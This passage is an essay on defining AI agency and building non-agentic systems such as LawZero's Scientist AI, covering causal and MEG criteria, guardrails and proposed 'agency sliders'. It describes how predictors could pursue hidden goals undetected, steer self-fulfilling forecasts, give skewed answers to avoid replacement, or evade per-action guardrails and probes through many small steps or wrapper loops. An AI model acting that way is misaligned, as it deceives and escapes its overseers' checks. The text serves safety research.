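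Whether agency is a natural kind depends on how strictly we define "natural kind". Some philosophers influenced by W. V. Quine count any category that is useful to science, and agency probably qualifies under that definition. A stricter definition that requires sharp boundaries would exclude agency, but it would also exclude biological species.

*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) describes an intermediate option, the homeostatic property cluster, which is a set of properties that causal mechanisms tend to keep together. Members of a species, for example, resemble one another because of shared ancestry and reproduction. The boundaries of such a cluster are fuzzy, and an individual case may lack some of the properties. The paper applies this idea to intelligence, but it seems to suit agency as well.

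The theorems describe one mechanism that could produce such a cluster, because any process that selects for success at long and varied goals also selects for a world model. Evolution provides another, since an animal that understood its surroundings but wanted nothing would be unlikely to leave offspring. These mechanisms could make agency a real pattern in nature even if its components can be separated. Similarly, wild grapes have seeds because vines need them to reproduce, but growers can produce seedless grapes by propagating vines from cuttings.

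## What each criterion implies for building AI without agency

A company that wants to build a capable AI system without agency has to know what to leave out and how to show that it has done so. Both depend on which criterion it uses.

### Removing a component or capping every dimension

If a criterion requires several properties for agency, removing any one of them is enough to make a system a non-agent. Under the pillar definition, for example, a company could keep a system's intelligence and remove its goals or its affordances. Affordances are the easiest to inspect, because a system's permissions show which tools it can use. The absence of goals is harder to establish, and an inspector would have to use a test from another criterion.

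In practice, removing a component may only mean reducing it below some threshold. For example, a system that answers questions always has some influence on the world, because people act on its answers.

The natural rule for a profile is to cap each dimension. A hospital using Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels, for example, might accept only systems rated at most 2 for autonomy and efficacy and at most 3 for goal complexity and generality. ChatGPT-3.5 in a chat window would pass, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools would exceed three of the four caps. AlphaGo would also fail because its autonomy level is 3, even though it can only play go. Caps limit agency without eliminating it, and inspectors have to recheck a system against them whenever someone deploys it in a new way.

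### Cutting the path from effects to policy

Under the causal definition, an agent adapts its policy to the effects of its actions. To avoid agency, a designer therefore has to prevent the effects of a system's outputs from shaping its policy, in training as well as in use. Freezing a recommender's parameters isn't enough if it has already been trained to select articles for their effect on users.

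LawZero, a research organization founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has written a rule of this kind for a planned system called the Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires that nothing in training rewards or selects a predictor for the consequences of deploying its answers. The rule covers the training objective, the way training updates the model and the choice among saved versions. The predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of its own answers.

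An inspector could check this rule by reading the training code and finding out how staff chose which version to keep. If they kept the version whose forecasts were most accurate after release, they broke the rule, because a predictor can improve its accuracy by influencing the events it predicts.

Behavior is a less reliable guide. Bengio and colleagues define a stricter property, consequence-invariance, under which a predictor treats equally likely futures alike, but they admit that it is hard to certify from the outside. In their example, a point moves one step left or right along a line. It moves right with whatever probability the predictor announces, as long as that probability is between 1/4 and 3/4. Any forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine what the predictor should announce.

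Consequence-invariance rules out many hidden goals but not all of them. For example, a predictor could steer the point toward +10 by announcing a 3/4 probability of moving right whenever the point is to the left of +10, and 1/4 whenever it is to the right. This violates consequence-invariance because left and right are interchangeable here, so the probabilities of moving right announced at −3 and +3 must add up to 1, and this predictor announces 3/4 at both. But a predictor that steers the point toward 0 satisfies the condition, since it announces 3/4 to the left of 0 and 1/4 to the right.

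Taken literally, the causal rule would forbid training any predictor. Kenton and colleagues count the critic in an actor-critic system as an agent that values accurate predictions. By the same reasoning, a predictor together with its training process is an agent that values a good score. A more useful rule is that the score must depend only on fixed data, not on anything the predictor's answers cause.

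LawZero's rule also allows a model's forecasts to affect the training of later versions. If a forecast of a bank's failure makes customers withdraw their money and the bank fails, a later version may learn from a dataset that includes the failure. No version gains anything from its own influence, but the sequence of versions adapts to what earlier ones did, much like a recommender that a company retrains every week. A strict reading of the causal definition would rule out this adaptation too.

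### Low scores for named outcomes

To use maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a company would name outcomes that the system should not pursue, such as staying switched on or changing users' opinions, and keep the system's MEG score for each one low. A low score is only weak evidence that the system lacks a goal, because the evaluator may have chosen the wrong outcomes or test situations.

A high score isn't always a bad sign either. Suppose a forecaster announces "rain" or "dry" each day, it rains on half the days, and people carry umbrellas exactly when the forecast is rain. If the forecaster is always right, it gets the maximum score of 0.69 nats for the outcome that people have umbrellas only when they need them, even if it only reports the weather. An evaluator who wanted low scores for every outcome would have to reject this forecaster because it is accurate.

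It makes more sense to name outcomes that accuracy alone wouldn't promote. The honest forecaster scores 0 for getting people to carry umbrellas whatever the weather, because it announces rain on half the days. A forecaster that announced rain every day to help an umbrella shop would score 0.69. But in a town where it rains on 90 percent of days, the honest forecaster would score 0.37, so a system's score should be compared with what an accurate system would score, which may not be zero.

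Under the method of Orseau and colleagues, developers would aim for a system that a device description predicts at least as well as an agent description does. For a predictor, the two descriptions can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose the predictor outputs a probability q for an event and scores ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Its average score is highest when q is the true probability. A device that reports the true probability and an agent that wants a high score would therefore give the same answers, as long as the answers don't affect the event.

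### When desires stop being useful for prediction

Under the intentional stance, a designer can only aim for a system that is no longer best predicted by attributing desires to it, because the criterion doesn't identify a part to remove. Current AI agents are far from this. According to Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, we can predict a system that learned by trial and error by treating it as if it wanted the things that earned it rewards in training.

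To check compliance, two people could predict a system's answers, one considering only what the evidence supports and the other also considering what the system might want. If the second person did no better, that would suggest the system complies. For example, an evaluator could ask for the probability that a bridge is safe, then ask again, adding that the company will replace the system if its answer is below 90 percent. A higher answer the second time would suggest that the system wants to avoid replacement. But the added sentence might also change what the system believes about the question, as with GPT-4 and the French instructions.

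Dennett argued that we should build intelligent tools, not artificial colleagues. One of his reasons was that an artificial agent couldn't make a credible promise, because it would have little to fear from being locked up or dismantled. But by his own definition, even a chess computer is an intentional system, with beliefs and desires. His advice must therefore be to avoid building a more demanding kind of agency, the kind that would let a machine take responsibility for what it does.

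### What the Scientist AI would compute

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Scientist AI as a capable system without agency. It takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability of Y given X.

The system has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and weights them by how well they fit and how simple they are. An inference machine, a neural network, then approximates the weighted average of the theories' predictions. If two equally well-supported theories give an action a 60 percent and a 0 percent chance of causing harm, the average is 30 percent. An ordinary network might instead settle on one of the theories and be overconfident.

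The system would also distinguish what people write from what is true. If its data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", it would treat as a fact only that someone wrote this. The sentence's truth and the writer's motives are both possible reasons why someone wrote it. Bengio and colleagues hope that a system that explains human writing this way won't adopt the goals of the people who wrote it, as a language model that imitates them might.

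The proposal constrains two of the three pillars of agency. It limits affordances by giving the system no choice about its output, since each question has one correct probability. It aims to eliminate goal-directedness through the way the system is trained. It doesn't limit intelligence, which is consistent with the world-model theorems because none of them shows that knowledge requires goals.

Bengio and colleagues think that removing one pillar would be enough, but they constrain two because agency comes in degrees and safety measures need redundancy. If each constraint had an independent 10 percent chance of failing, both would fail only 1 percent of the time, but the second would add much less protection if a single event could defeat both.

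### How agency could return

Bengio and colleagues discuss several ways such a system might become an agent, including through forecasts that make themselves true. Suppose a bank has a 5 percent chance of failing if the system announces 5 percent, and a 99 percent chance if it announces 99 percent, because customers would panic. Either forecast would be correct once announced. The expected logarithmic score is −0.20 for the first forecast and −0.06 for the second, which is better. A system that chose forecasts to maximize its score would therefore announce 99 percent, and the bank would almost certainly fail.

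The 2025 proposal avoids this by asking for the probability assuming nobody will see the answer. The 2026 version lets the system take its answer's influence into account, and has the surrounding software choose between such forecasts using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as which one leads to less harm.

Questions with impossible premises pose another risk. The probability of Y given X is the probability of X and Y together divided by the probability of X. If X is impossible, this is 0/0, and training doesn't determine the answer. A hidden goal could then influence the answer without making the system less accurate, so the proposal is to reject questions with impossible or extremely unlikely premises.

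Some theories in the world model might contain hidden agendas. Bengio and colleagues reply that an agenda makes a theory longer, and that 10 extra bits reduce its prior probability by a factor of 1,024. The agenda would also use computing power that the system needs for accurate predictions. This argument is weaker against an agenda that helps to explain the data, because the better fit could make up for the lower prior probability.

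Someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carrying out its answers and feeding the results back in. To make this harder to do by accident, the system keeps no memory between questions.

### LawZero's safety theorem

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. The plan still follows the two-pillar strategy, which Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues summarize in a non-technical overview. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components at scale. LawZero (2026) also reports that Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars in September.

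The main theoretical result is a theorem in the July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues. It concerns a predictor that works behind a guardrail, a check that withholds any answer the predictor itself expects to increase the risk of a specified harm too much. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would still raise that risk above a chosen limit. The theorem states that

Pr(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

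We group randomly initialized predictors by how inaccurate they are. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof is a few lines long because it assumes that C has a limit. The result is reassuring only if both numbers are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects, and so does not directly favor the dangerous ones.

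They argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and seriously harming 100 users would require the predictor to misjudge 100 replies to each user. If 1 percent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. If a single flaw, such as a tendency to overlook the harm done by flattery, caused all 10,000 errors, they wouldn't be independent, and the share could be close to 1 percent. Researchers could test the claim that R is small by looking for dangerous predictors among those with similar accuracy. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't prove it. The paper leaves empirical tests to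 future work.

### A predictor in an action loop

Suppose the predictor works as intended, and an engineer puts it into an action loop to keep a website running. When the site goes down, a short program queries the predictor for the probability that each possible repair will bring it back within an hour. The predictor returns 0.3 for restarting the server, 0.7 for installing a patch and 0.5 for restoring the previous version. The program installs the patch, adds the result to the next query and repeats the process until the site works.

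The table shows how each criterion classifies the predictor, the loop's code and the two together.

| Criterion | Predictor | Loop code | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pillars | Not an agent, has no goal | Not an agent, lacks intelligence | Agent |
| Profile | High generality, low autonomy | Low generality, high autonomy | High on both |
| Causal definition | Not an agent | Not an agent | Agent |
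| Agents versus devices | Undecided | Device | Agent, given enough varied problems |
| MEG for a working site | 0 alone, 1.10 in the loop | 0 alone, 1.10 with the predictor | 1.10 |
| Intentional stance | Predictable from the evidence | Predictable from its code | Best predicted by its goal |

The predictor isn't an agent under the causal criterion, even though its answers can seem to adapt. If it learns that the patch has started to break the site, its answer for the patch might fall from 0.7 to 0.1, but the answer would fall just as much if nobody were going to act on it. An agent's choices stop responding to such changes when its actions have no effect. The loop's code isn't an agent either, because it always picks the repair with the highest number. The predictor and the loop together are an agent, since the combined system would stop installing the patch because of what the patch does.

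MEG can't identify which part of a system has the goal. Always picking the best of three repairs gives the maximum score of ln 3, or 1.10 nats. The whole system gets this score, but so does the predictor if we treat the loop as part of its environment and count which repair it rates highest as its decision, which is the same problem as with the accurate weather forecaster.

The Scientist AI's two constraints can also fail together in this loop. The engineer gives the loop a goal by choosing the question, and gives it affordances by letting the program carry out repairs. The record of past results provides the memory that the predictor lacks. The two constraints may still protect against a goal that emerges by accident in training, but they do little to stop someone who wants to build an agent.

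### Who has to withhold agency

The predictor's developer can't guarantee that nobody will build an agent with it. Bengio and colleagues state that the whole system may be an agent even if the predictor is not. As long as the developer controls access, it can refuse some questions and watch for signs of a loop. Once others have their own copies of the predictor, whoever writes or runs the loop decides whether there is an agent. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues therefore call for laws and international treaties as well as technical safeguards.

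The predictor can also supervise an agent. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the surrounding software proposes to install a patch, and a non-agentic predictor forecasts the likely consequences. The combined system is still an agent, so the claim that it is safe now depends on a trustworthy predictor being able to stop it, rather than on the absence of an agent.

Checking one action at a time may miss risk that builds up over many actions. LawZero's guardrail compares the log-odds of harm if the system acts with the log-odds if it doesn't. Suppose it blocks any increase of 0.5 or more. It would block a repair that raised the risk of losing customers' data from 1 to 2 percent, because the log-odds would rise by 0.70. It would allow a repair that raised the risk from 1 to 1.2 percent, an increase of 0.18. But if 20 repairs each raised the log-odds by that much, the risk would reach about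 29 percent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that safe-looking steps can add up in this way, and that developers must check the whole sequence separately.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that the EU AI Act does not define "agent" and that it defines the AI systems it regulates partly by their ability to infer how to generate outputs that can influence their surroundings. The Act lists predictions among these outputs, so a company couldn't avoid the Act just by removing agency from its product.

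If one company builds a system around another's general-purpose model, the Act treats the model and the system separately. The model's provider, the system's provider and the organization that deploys the system each have their own obligations. This fits the website example, where the agency comes from how someone uses the model. But the strictest rules depend on a system's use, so one that screens job applicants is high-risk whether or not it is an agent. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

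### Measuring agency in order to limit it

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Seán Boddy and Joshua Joseph propose that regulators measure and limit agency directly. They want to reduce the risks that motivate the Scientist AI while keeping some of the benefits of agents. Their profile has three dimensions:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding, whatever the task requires.
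- Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking people for clarification.
- Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first approaches fail.

These dimensions are meant to be independent of intelligence. This is doubtful for goal persistence, because its definition includes finding new strategies after a failure, which takes intelligence.

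To measure each dimension, they would train a linear probe to read it from a model's internal activity during multi-step tasks. A second probe would supply a direction v for changing that activity. At selected layers, the software would replace the activity h with h + αv, adjusting α until the first probe's reading reached a target between −1 and 1. They call these controls "agency sliders". Chen and colleagues had already used a similar method to change a language model's representation of its user, including the user's age and education.

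Regulators could then require tests before release, set different limits for different industries and ban systems above a certain level of agency. Insurers could charge more for systems with more of it. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent in critical infrastructure should have low preference rigidity and little independence but high goal persistence, so that it is reliable. A research assistant could have more independence.

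The proposal still needs empirical validation, and one result gives some reason to doubt it. Luo and colleagues pushed a model's activity in the direction a probe had identified, with little consistent effect on its moves. The slider software would stop adjusting once the probe's reading reached the target, even if the model's behavior hadn't changed. A regulator would therefore also need behavioral tests, such as blocking a model's first approach to a task and counting how many others it tries.

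Those tests would also have to cover the software around the model. A developer might turn goal persistence down until the model gives up after one failure. A loop that prompts the model to try another approach after every failure would make the whole system persistent again, but the probe's reading would stay low.
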